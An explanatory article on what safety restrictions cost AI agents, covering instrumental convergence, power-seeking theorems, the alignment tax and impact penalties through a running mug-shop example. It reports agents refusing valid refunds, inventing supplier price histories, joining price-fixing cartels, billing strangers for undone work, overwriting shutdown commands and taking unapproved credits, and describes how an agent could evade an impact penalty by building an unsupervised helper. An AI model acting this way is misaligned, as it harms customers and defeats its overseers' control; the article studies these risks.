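# What safety restrictions cost AI systems in performance: avoiding instrumental goals, short-sighted training, and limited sensors and actuators

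## What is given up when an AI system is restricted for safety?

Developers can make an AI system safer by training it not to seek power or resist shutdown, rewarding it only for near-term results, or limiting what it can observe and do. Each of these restrictions may also make the system worse at its job, so developers have to weigh the added safety against any loss in performance.

Engineers in other fields are familiar with the tradeoff between safety and performance. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems with language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots and most AI agents, gives the example of an automatic controller for an industrial plant. If the controller is built to withstand the worst disturbances, it performs less well in average conditions. Similarly, training a language model to be a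 harmless assistant can make it less helpful. According to the survey, though, researchers still understand these tradeoffs poorly.

### A shop agent and the vocabulary of reinforcement learning

An agent is a system that repeatedly takes in information and acts on it. An AI agent might, for example, run a small online shop selling mugs. Its sensors are all the channels that bring it information, including the order list, the inbox, web pages, its own notes and, in a broad sense, the data it learned from. Its actuators are the channels through which it affects the world, such as emails to suppliers, changes to the website, and payments. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action.

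In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of the Claude model ran vending machines in several offices. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages a simulated vending machine business for one year.

Designers can train a policy by reinforcement learning, which is a form of trial and error. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number produced by the designer's scoring rule, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. One complete run of the task, say thirty days of trading, is an episode. The return adds up the rewards of an episode, usually counting later ones for less:

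G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is today's reward, r₂ is tomorrow's, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 1, a reward on the last day counts as much as the same reward today, and if γ is 0, only today's reward counts. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximize total reward over the whole episode, so a reward on day 30 can reinforce something the agent did on day 2.

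The Q-value of an action is the return an agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Suppose an agent runs a shop, and its reward is the day's takings in dollars. On Monday it can clear its last mugs at a discount, which brings in $60 at once and nothing later, or spend $20 on new stock, which brings in $50 on Tuesday and $50 on Wednesday. If γ, the weight on future rewards, is 1, the Q-values are 60 for the clearance and 80 for restocking. At 0.9, restocking still has the higher Q-value, 65.5 to 60. Below about 0.86, the clearance has the higher Q-value, and at 0 the Q-value of restocking is −20.

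Restocking is an instrumental goal, something an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. A few instrumental goals, such as staying switched on and getting more money, help with almost any final goal, whether the agent sells mugs, books flights or runs a laboratory. Researchers call these convergent instrumental goals, and they worry about them because an agent that pursues them hard enough may work against the people in charge of it. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), the paper that introduced the simulated vending business, notes that the test also measures the ability to acquire capital, which many hypothetical dangerous scenarios require.

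Reward hacking means getting high reward in a way the designer would reject. If the reward is the shop's bank balance, the agent can raise it by selling more mugs, and also by ignoring customers with a valid claim to a refund. Andon Labs scores its simulated shops only on the final balance, and the runs in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) include plenty of this. An agent built on Claude Opus 5.5 refused refunds. It also sent a new supplier an invented price history, which it had made by multiplying the prices it really paid by about 0.79. (These agents were taking a test and not undergoing training, so the episode shows what a money-only score leaves out. It doesn't show that such a score taught them to lie.)

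### Three ways to restrict the shop

The owner could have the agent trained not to protect itself or hoard resources. It would not build up a private cash reserve, copy itself, or delay an owner who wants to switch it off. This is meant to prevent loss of control, where an agent has gathered so much money and access that nobody can stop it. But the restriction might also make the agent worse at its job, since even an honest shop uses a cash reserve to get through a slow month.

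Another option is myopic training, which rewards the agent each day only for that day's work. It is meant to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps. For example, the agent might persuade the owner on Monday to judge the shop by its five-star reviews, then start writing the reviews itself on Tuesday. If Tuesday's reward never reinforces Monday's action, training can't teach the whole scheme. But it also can't teach the agent to restock for future sales unless Monday's reward already reflects the value of new stock.

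Limits on an agent's sensors and actuators are meant to reduce the damage it can do, by mistake or on purpose, through the channels open to it. For example, an agent could be allowed to read orders but not move money. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven agents each had $300, an unlocked computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. Together they earned nothing. One of them, built on the Qwen 3.8 model, sent so many emails that its providers blocked them. It then used a payment service to bill strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done.

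Anthropic took a cautious approach with its own shopkeeping agent, giving it a web browser for comparing suppliers but no payment interface. The agent always had to check with a person before buying, so it could not make purchases when no one was available.

### The tradeoff and the Pareto frontier

A safety-performance tradeoff is a design choice that lowers risk and also lowers some measure of usefulness, such as profit, speed or autonomy. Suppose the mug shop's owner compares four designs and gets these results (the figures are invented):

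| Design | Safety: days without a harmful action, per 1,000 | Performance: monthly profit |
|---|---|---|
| A. No restrictions | 900 | $1,000 |
| B. Payments capped at $50 each | 960 | $920 |
| C. No web access, payments unlimited | 940 | $700 |
| D. Owner makes every payment | 995 | $650 |

Design C is a bad choice whatever the owner cares about, because B is both safer and more profitable. In technical terms, B dominates C. *AEP* (2026), a paper on networks of cooperating AI agents, gives the usual definition. It represents each policy as a list of scores, with the sign of any cost flipped so that larger is always better. One policy dominates another if it scores at least as high on every item and higher on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. In the mug shop, these are A, B and D.

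The frontier shows what each step costs, but not which of those three options is best. Going from A to B removes 60 harmful days per thousand for $80 a month. Going from B to D removes another 35 for $270 more a month. An owner who sells mugs may well stop at B, but if a single bad payment could ruin the business, D looks well worth the extra money.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) discuss "safer design patterns", which are design choices that help with safety but aren't enough to ensure it. They recommend that developers expand the Pareto frontier between safety and performance, typically by improving the performance of a safe design. Because a developer often has to settle on a single design, the researchers also recommend measuring both the gain in safety and the loss in performance, in a setting as close as possible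 to the real deployment.

The mug shop could expand the frontier with something as simple as a page where the owner approves a whole day's payments in one minute. If that raises D's profit from $650 to $930 with no loss of safety, D dominates B, and there is no longer a reason to use the payment cap. Occasionally there is no tradeoff between safety and performance. Shah and colleagues give the example of models that write out their reasoning before they answer, which improves their results and also makes them easier to oversee.

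Still, the frontier can be hard to improve. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) compares many ways of training language-model agents and finds that safer agents tended to be less helpful, with results falling roughly along a straight line (R² = 0.77, meaning that the line accounts for 77% of the variation). Even training for both at once only moved the agents to another point on that line. Yet a fairly simple behaviour did better. Agents that used their tools to gather information and then offered the user clear options, without acting themselves, usually got a perfect safety score and a high helpfulness score. Some of the models that supplied the training data also scored well on both. A measured frontier therefore reflects the designs and training methods that people have tried, and a better one may exist.

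Safety is harder to measure than profit. Design B has 40 harmful days in a thousand and D has 5. If harmful days occur independently, a thirty-day trial of B has a 29% chance of showing none, and B would then look at least as safe as D. Thirty days of profit figures, however, will give the owner a fair estimate of how much a design earns. Short trials therefore tend to show the cost of a restriction more clearly than its benefit, and this problem grows as the harm becomes rarer.

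### The alignment tax

This cost is also commonly called the alignment tax, "alignment" being the work of getting an AI system to do what its developers intend. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike defines it as any additional cost of aligning a system and divides it into three parts. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned version, a development tax is the extra money and labour needed to build the system, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. A restriction can impose a small tax of one kind and a large tax of another. For example, withholding a payment interface from the shop's system takes an afternoon to set up but limits what the system can do every day afterwards.

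Leike also proposes converting a performance tax into money by measuring how much extra computation the safer model needs during use to get back to the old level of performance. If it has to make two attempts at every task and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, the tax is 30%. Leike gives 40% for this last case because he counts all four attempts, not just the three extra ones. The conversion only works where more computation helps, and more computation won't let the mug shop's agent make a payment if it has no way to pay.

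The tolerable size of the tax depends on market competition. Leike suggests that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive for a company whose customers can easily switch to a rival. A tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research, because they don't need to compete in a market.

Fine-tuning a model on safety data can reduce its general performance, but this loss does not seem inevitable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the "safety tax" as the general performance that a model will "inevitably" lose in such training, and it cites studies that measured losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Leike points to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. Its first version scored worse on some translation and question-answering benchmarks,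 yet human evaluators on average preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had no such training.

### What "performance" can mean

That last result depends on what counts as performance. Shah and colleagues concede in a footnote that safety is part of performance, since nobody wants an unsafe agent. They use the word to mean some narrower quality, such as cost, speed or reasoning ability, which changes from one tradeoff to the next.

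The most important distinction in studying restrictions is between measured reward, which is the number the scoring rule produces, and true success, which is how well the agent did the job its designer had in mind, judged with full knowledge of what it did. Suppose the unrestricted shop agent reports $1,000 a month, of which $200 is refunds it wrongly withheld. A restricted agent makes the same sales, pays the refunds and reports $800. Its measured reward is 20% lower, but its true success is higher. Anyone who looks only at the score will record a 20% loss from the restriction, even though the owner lost only money that was owed to customers.

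Results from real models are harder to interpret, because the models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one restriction. Andon Labs reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing cartels in all six games in which it competed against other shops, while its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and never took part. Opus 5.5 also made less money, $9,235 against $11,182, but this is weak evidence that honesty lowers earnings. Those balances come from solo runs, which had no rival shops to collude with, and Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers. The highest earner, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, made $15,515 and never lied. Measuring the effect of a single restriction requires changing that restriction and holding the rest fixed.

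A slower AI system can also be more successful. When Anthropic made its AI shopkeeper double-check prices and delivery times before answering requests, customers faced higher prices and longer waits, but the quotes were more realistic. Anthropic counts this double-checking among the changes that helped the business most.

Restricting an AI system can also require more human labour. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test from December 2026, three models each ran five real online businesses, and all fifteen lost money (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, but it sold nothing and filed 21 requests for human help. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales and lost an average of $203. Gemini 4 Neon lost the most, an average of $256, but was the most independent, completing tasks that the others passed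 to a person. It also twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms. The ranking means little with only five businesses per model and 77 hours of trading, but a different model led on each of profit, sales and independence.

Estimates of what a restriction costs often leave out this labour. The mug shop whose owner makes every payment earns $650 a month. If the payments take ten hours a month and the owner values an hour at $20, the shop earns $450 after subtracting the value of that time. An unrestricted shop that needs none of the owner's time earns $1,000, so the restriction costs $550 a month rather than $350.

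## Can an agent be useful without seeking power or self-preservation?

An agent with no instrumental goals would be useless, since even a robot that makes coffee may first have to buy milk. The concern is with convergent instrumental goals, which include staying switched on, gaining resources and keeping one's goals unchanged, rather than with subgoals like buying milk.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

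One of the two main sources of the idea is *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which Stephen Omohundro argued that rational agents converge on subgoals such as self-preservation. They do so, as *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes his argument, because these subgoals maximize the probability that the agent will fulfil its goals. Omohundro called them drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists them as self-improvement, protecting the content of one's goals, self-protection, acquiring resources and rational economic behaviour.

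The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that attaining certain instrumental goals "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis. His examples overlap with Omohundro's but also include better technology.

Neither argument assumes that an AI system fears death or enjoys power. An agent that sells mugs has a reason to resist being switched off because it can't sell mugs while it is off. It also has a reason to resist a change of goals, since it will sell fewer mugs if someone makes it care about plates instead.

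### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) stated part of the thesis mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They describe an agent's world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each state. They ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

Suppose an agent has two possible actions. One shuts it down for good. The other takes it to a hub, from which it can move on to a workshop, a library or a garden and then stay there forever. Draw the reward of every state independently from the same continuous distribution, and don't discount later rewards. Because the agent spends forever in its end state, the rewards it collects on the way make no difference, and the optimal policy heads for the end state with the highest reward. Each of the four end states is equally likely to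 have it. Going to the hub is therefore optimal with probability 3/4, and shutting down with probability 1/4. If the hub led to 99 end states, the probability would be 99%. (If the agent cared only about the very next reward, it would compare the hub itself with shutdown, and the probability would be 1/2. This is one reason for interest in agents with short horizons.)

The theorems don't depend on rewards being random. Any four different rewards, say 10, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of these, and one of the places beyond the hub gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues define "most" in this way, by shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states and counting how many of the shuffled versions favour each action. They prove that agents maximizing average reward tend to avoid ending up in any single end state if others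 are available, and shutdown is often a single end state. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible futures. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over many reward functions, of how well an agent could do from there:

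POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the highest return the agent can get starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect, and E is the average over reward functions. The factor in front keeps power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the hub has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

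In some environments, gaining more power is not optimal for most reward functions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, includes an environment where one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3, yet the action that gains more power is optimal with probability only 1/3. This can happen because power measures the average value of the best available outcome, while the probability measures only how often an action is optimal.

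The theorems also rest on strong assumptions. They cover optimal policies in worlds that have a finite number of states and that the agent can fully observe. Trained policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over to such policies but leave that to future work. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

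Moreover, designers choose reward functions deliberately, not at random. If the designer of the hub world gives shutdown a reward of 10 and everything else a lower reward, shutting down is optimal. The theorems show that such reward functions are a minority, but not that a designer will fail to find one or that an agent trained on one would be bad at its job.

### Being useful and being pursued

An agent won't necessarily pursue power just because power would be useful to it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence moves from the claim that power would help many agents to the claim that many agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument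 that AI will cause a catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that many agents will pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control. An agent that runs a shop and keeps some cash for a slow month is seeking resources, but only in the way that an employee who expects to be paid is.

Thorstad also doubts that counting shuffled reward functions is much evidence about real agents. Suppose a man values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a man who would rob her. It doesn't follow that the first man could easily have turned out like the second, because his values weren't set at random by his upbringing, and an AI's values aren't set at random by training either.

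In another objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large group of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If the hub still leads to three end states and Dreamland contains nine, going to the hub is optimal with probability only 3/12. Developers could then make an agent safe just by adding harmless states. A natural reply is that a sophisticated agent would see all nine states as similar and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but it implies that the number of end states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number.

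These objections don't refute the mathematics, but they make the theorems much less reliable as forecasts. They also don't show that training will produce safe values, and Thorstad's evidence on that point is weak. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. But a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question tells us little about what an agent will do halfway through a job. For example, the shop agent that sent a supplier an invented price history could probably have explained why that was wrong.

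A more careful version of the instrumental convergence claim still holds. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) treats power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities over outcomes, that an agent can bring about. He imagines an agent whose goals are unknown and who is equally likely to want any outcome. If one option lets this agent do everything a second option would, and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. Survival roughly fits this description, as does information the agent can get without giving anything up.

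Most real choices, however, open some possibilities and close others, so there may be no fact about which option gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option A lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome should take A, which rules it out. An agent that wants just one of the four should take B, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict such choices without more information about the agent's goals.

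The exception is near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would be well placed to achieve its goals, whatever they were. Most agents would therefore find the chance to gain such power tempting, unless getting it required a large sacrifice or they were already doing very well. Tarsney thinks convergence may predict relatively little where nobody can get near that much power and trying for it is risky. For a mug shop's agent, which is in that position, the thesis implies a reason to stay switched on but doesn't predict whether the agent will prefer a bigger cash reserve or a bigger warehouse.

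### Do hard tasks require dangerous subgoals?

Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, argue from the work that people will want AI to do. Put briefly, their argument runs:

1. Hard tasks, such as curing cancer, need long plans.
2. Long plans meet obstacles that nobody foresaw, so the agent must be good at getting past obstacles in general.
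3. An agent with that general skill can also get past people who interfere with it.

They add that current training methods specify an agent's goals imprecisely, so the agent will probably pursue something other than what its developers intended, and people will then be obstacles to its goals. If all of this is right, an agent can't be useful for hard tasks without being dangerous.

The claim about long plans holds for the tasks Barnett and Gillen have in mind, which are on the scale of the Manhattan Project. For these tasks, developers can describe the result they want but not the steps to reach it. Much valuable work is less demanding. Barnett and Gillen concede in a footnote that AI systems can easily be both safe and able to do tasks like writing relatively simple code, and that such systems can be economically useful. Their argument is therefore no reason to think that an agent must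 seek power to run a mug shop.

Barnett and Gillen's claim about obstacles is stronger. A developer can't prepare a response to every problem that might arise in years of research, and prepared responses wouldn't help with an entirely new kind of problem. It is easier to build an agent that pursues the desired result and works out how to handle each problem as it appears. People could do some of this work instead, for example by deciding what the AI should learn next. But Barnett and Gillen expect research to move little faster than human researchers can if the AI has to wait for people to understand each step. If people simply approve whatever the AI asks to learn, they keep little control. Waiting for people to understand each step reduces performance, possibly by a very large amount, but it doesn't make safe and useful work impossible.

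The step from getting past obstacles to getting past people is the most disputable. The skills that get a shop agent past a supplier who won't deliver might well get it past an owner who won't approve a payment, but the agent might not choose to use them that way. Barnett and Gillen accept that powerful agents need not pursue results "by any means necessary" and could have constraints on their behaviour, but they worry that the constraints will be shallow. For instance, an agent with a rule against false statements can still mislead people with true ones.

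They also describe a hypothetical AI that developers train to make money legally. It might learn to care only about money and develop a separate habit of rejecting actions that look like stealing. In training, it would behave just like an AI that cared about the law. Later, it might get around the habit by hiring someone else to do the illegal part.

Thorstad replies that an AI's mistakes about its goals become rarer and smaller as its training covers more kinds of situations. So the disagreement is about whether a constraint learned in training will hold when the agent meets a new obstacle and could complete its task by breaking the constraint. Researchers can test this, at least for small obstacles.

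### Tests of language models

Several groups have looked for convergent instrumental goals in language models. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, cites experiments by Anthropic and two AI safety organizations, Palisade Research and Apollo Research, in which AI agents resisted deactivation, misrepresented what they were doing and, in some cases, tried to copy themselves to other machines. Chin attributes this behavior to the pursuit of a goal by a system that has tools and is aware of its situation, rather than to a survival instinct.

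Many of these tests are hard to interpret. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares them to 1970s attempts to teach apes human language. Those studies seemed to succeed until Herb Terrace reviewed hours of video and found that trainers had unknowingly cued a chimpanzee named Nim to make the right signs. The paper, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, finds similar faults in much of the research on AI "scheming", which often relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as evidence, and describes models as if they had human intentions.

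In one test of shutdown avoidance, models working through a series of maths problems received an instruction to shut down. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. Summerfield and colleagues note that models in such tests often have conflicting instructions to answer as many questions as possible and to let themselves be shut down. They compare this to telling a model to recommend one dessert while also telling it that another is better. Nobody would see a threat to humanity if the model wavered between the two desserts. Later analysis of the maths test attributed much of the resistance to ambiguous instructions and the models' sensitivity to exact wording.

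Scoring can be a further weakness. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses a second language model as a judge to score each response from 0 to 1 for how clearly it shows unrequested goals such as self-preservation, so the score depends on the judge's reading of the text.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, designed a test that avoids many of these problems. They gave ten models seven ordinary office and computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one job, a cloud computing budget is about to run out. The agent can scale down services and ask for an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent has to finish an analysis before its computer is switched off, and can tamper with the shutdown controls. The researchers scored each run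 mainly by checking what had changed on the computer, and they varied the conditions one at a time:

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| Same, but the task is described as critical | 4 |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 14 |
| Shortcut allowed | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless for the task | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

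Agents took a shortcut in 5.1% of the 1,680 runs. They took it far more often when it was the only way to finish the task, and almost never when it served no purpose, which suggests that they took it because it was useful. In most of the runs where an agent took the shortcut, it had tried the official procedure first. This is decent evidence of instrumental behaviour but much weaker evidence of convergence, which would require the same subgoals to appear across many different final goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also found no direct evidence of strategic planning against users.

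The models also differed a great deal. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none in 168 runs each, though their true rates could still be about 2%. When the budget job's official procedure left a shortfall of 500 credits, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. So skill at office work does not by itself make an agent break rules to get past an obstacle. However, the jobs were short and simulated, and the result may not hold for research that takes years.

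The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much obedience reduces performance. When the official procedure worked, agents finished 98.9% of the jobs, nearly always by following it, so they had little to gain from breaking the rules. When the procedure was blocked, they finished only 12%. Most of that drop is in measured performance rather than in usefulness, because an employer who really wanted the finance department to approve transfers would be glad that the agent stopped.

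### Managing instrumental goals

Developers could also try to manage instrumental goals instead of eliminating them, by letting an agent pursue resources or its own continued operation up to a limit and through approved channels. The mug shop's agent might hold up to $500 in reserve and ask the owner for more, but have no say over when she switches it off. Some of the jobs in *Instrumental Choices* already work this way. In one, an agent looks after a training run that is due to be cut off. It is allowed to save the run's progress and request more time, but not to disable the controls that end the run.

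Simple measures can make such limits more effective. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran a follow-up with the two Gemini models on the three jobs that had produced the most shortcuts. With the official procedure blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but only 4 of 18 when they were reminded of the policy. Stating the limit in the prompt and giving the agent an official way to report that it was stuck each had the same effect. Most of the remaining cases came from the budget job, where the tool for transferring credits was still available. The samples are small, but none of these measures removes anything an agent needs to do the job honestly.

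Barnett and Gillen's argument applies here too, because limits are constraints that a capable agent may find a way around. They doubt that developers can give an AI goals modest enough to be safe yet ambitious enough for hard research. An agent that stays within a $500 limit because it has found no profitable way to evade it may exceed the limit as it becomes more capable. A developer who doesn't want to depend on the limit can try to change the agent's goals, for example by training it to be indifferent to shutdown or by penalizing it for gaining power.

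## What does it cost to train an agent not to seek power or resist shutdown?

An agent trained only on task reward may learn to gather power, because power helps with so many goals. An impact penalty discourages this by deducting reward for actions that change what the agent could achieve, or the state of the world, more than a default action would. The default is usually to do nothing. But doing the task also changes the world, so the penalty can discourage that too.

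### Attainable utility preservation

The owner of the mug shop could list everything the agent must not do, such as emptying the bank account or signing a ten-year lease, but she would never finish the list. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) does without one. The designer picks one or more auxiliary goals, which can be quite arbitrary, such as filling the storeroom with plates. The agent never has to pursue them, but it loses reward when an action changes how well it could pursue them. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use this reward:

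R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R(s, a) is the ordinary task reward for taking action a in state s. Qᵢ is the action's Q-value for the i-th of n auxiliary goals, assuming the agent then pursues that goal as well as possible. ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose there is one auxiliary goal and λ is 0.5. The shop agent could buy a bankrupt rival's whole stock, which is worth 2 in task reward but shifts the auxiliary Q-value by 3, so it scores 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5. An ordinary order from the usual supplier is worth 1.5 and shifts the Q-value by 0.5, so it scores 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. The agent places the ordinary order and gives up 0.5 of task reward. With λ below 0.2, it would buy the rival's stock. With λ above 3, even the ordinary order would score less than zero, and the agent would do nothing, assuming inaction earns no reward.

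The formula uses the absolute size of the change, so it penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. A loss suggests that the agent has broken something. A gain across many goals is roughly what "power" means in the power-seeking theorems. The penalty also discourages the agent from resisting shutdown. If the owner is about to switch it off, doing nothing would leave it unable to pursue any goal, so disabling the switch would greatly change its Q-values compared with doing nothing and lead to a large penalty.

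Turner and colleagues suspect that an arbitrary goal can protect the things an owner cares about because the best returns available to an agent for many different goals tend to rise and fall together. For example, a fire in the storeroom is bad for both selling mugs and storing plates.

### The SafeLife experiments

Early tests of AUP used tiny grids with a few dozen states. The 2020 experiments moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of states based on Conway's Game of Life. Each cell is alive or dead, and its next state depends on how many of its neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread unpredictably. The agent moves around and can create or destroy cells next to it. It earns reward for building grey cells in marked areas or, in one task, for removing red cells. The grid also contains patterns of green cells, which the task reward ignores. The side-effect score measures how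 much the arrangement of green cells at the end of an episode differs from what it would have been without the agent.

The baseline agent trained for five million steps on the task reward alone, using a standard algorithm called PPO. The AUP agent had the same number of steps but spent the first 100,000 wandering at random, while a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number. Making that number large became the only auxiliary goal. The agent then spent a million steps learning Q-values for this goal, and only after that did it train on the task, with a penalty that grew gradually. (Two of the four tasks used slightly different schedules.)

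| Task | AUP's reward against the baseline | AUP's side effects as a share of the baseline's |
|---|---|---|
| Building, easy version | Higher | 28% |
| Removing red cells | About equal | About 75% |
| Building, with more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Building, with new cells appearing at random | 111% | 39% |

The AUP agent also finished its episodes on the last task in about two thirds of the time. It was slower and less successful when more green cells were in the way, taking about 780 steps per episode compared with 472.

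A cruder method penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its starting value. This agent earned less reward than the AUP agent on all four tasks, though it caused fewer side effects on two of them. When new cells appeared at random, it wandered about and usually earned no reward, because the grid drifts from its starting state whatever the agent does. Another alternative, relative reachability, penalizes the agent for making states harder to reach. Turner and colleagues point out that the simple way of computing it needs an estimate for every pair of states, which is infeasible when there are billions of states.

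The agent's performance depends heavily on the weight of the penalty. In further runs on the easy building task, the usual final weight of 0.1 kept 98% of the baseline's reward with just over half its side effects. A weight of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving entirely. An agent that never moves is safe but useless, as the shop agent would be with λ above 3.

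A penalty can raise an agent's reward only if the agent isn't already earning as much as possible, and trained agents rarely are. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, who created SafeLife, had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance, and Turner and colleagues accept that this may be true of optimal policies. For trained agents, they suggest that the AUP penalty may accidentally act as shaping, an extra reward signal that can speed up learning by giving the agent feedback between the task's own rare rewards. In support, they note that once the penalty phase began, the AUP agent learned faster than the baseline had, and on two tasks it reached the baseline's final reward at about the same step despite its late start. If they are right, the gain depends on the agent being a poor learner, and it should shrink as agents get closer to optimal play.

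The experiments tested agents on the same grids they had trained on, and side effects tended to rise as the number of training grids grew. The experiments also measured damage to green cells, so they show that AUP can prevent collateral damage with little loss of performance, but are only indirect evidence about power-seeking.

### Giving power to another agent

An agent can escape AUP's penalty by giving power to something else, because the formula measures only what the agent itself could achieve. Suppose the shop agent writes a second program that sells mugs as aggressively as it can, using accounts the first agent can't touch. The first agent's ability to fill the storeroom with plates stays about the same, so it receives almost no penalty, even though it has created a powerful program that nobody approved.

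An obedient helper would not get around the penalty. If the agent could order the helper to buy plates, the agent's own Q-values would rise, triggering the penalty. To avoid it, the agent would have to build a helper that ignores its orders and leaves its abilities unchanged. That is harder, but a capable agent might manage it. The designer could count a helper's abilities as the agent's own, but would then need a rule for which programs, companies and people count as helpers. The SafeLife results don't test any of this, because agents in that game can't build other agents.

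### Penalties for language-model agents

In 2023 Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark made of text-based choose-your-own-adventure games. The choices carry game rewards and labels for 13 kinds of unethical behaviour, such as stealing, deception and betrayal, so researchers can compare an agent's rewards with its behaviour.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, tried an AUP-style penalty on two of these games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rates how useful each available action is. Five smaller models also rate the action, on qualities such as honesty and fairness, and it loses points to the extent that their ratings differ from their ratings of the safest option. The penalty grows after a violation and shrinks after a clean step, to keep violations near a chosen target. All of this happens while the agent is playing, not in training, but the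 tradeoff is much the same. In one of the two games, *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the results were:

| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest option | 0% | 35.0 |

The agent first avoided two fifths of its violations without losing reward, since the difference between 54.0 and 55.5 is well within the variation between runs. Further reductions did lower reward, by 27% at the strictest target. An agent that always took the safest option still kept 65% of the reward, which suggests that good behaviour doesn't reduce reward very severely in this game. The figures come from ten runs of one game, and another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations, so the counts depend on how it interpreted the story.

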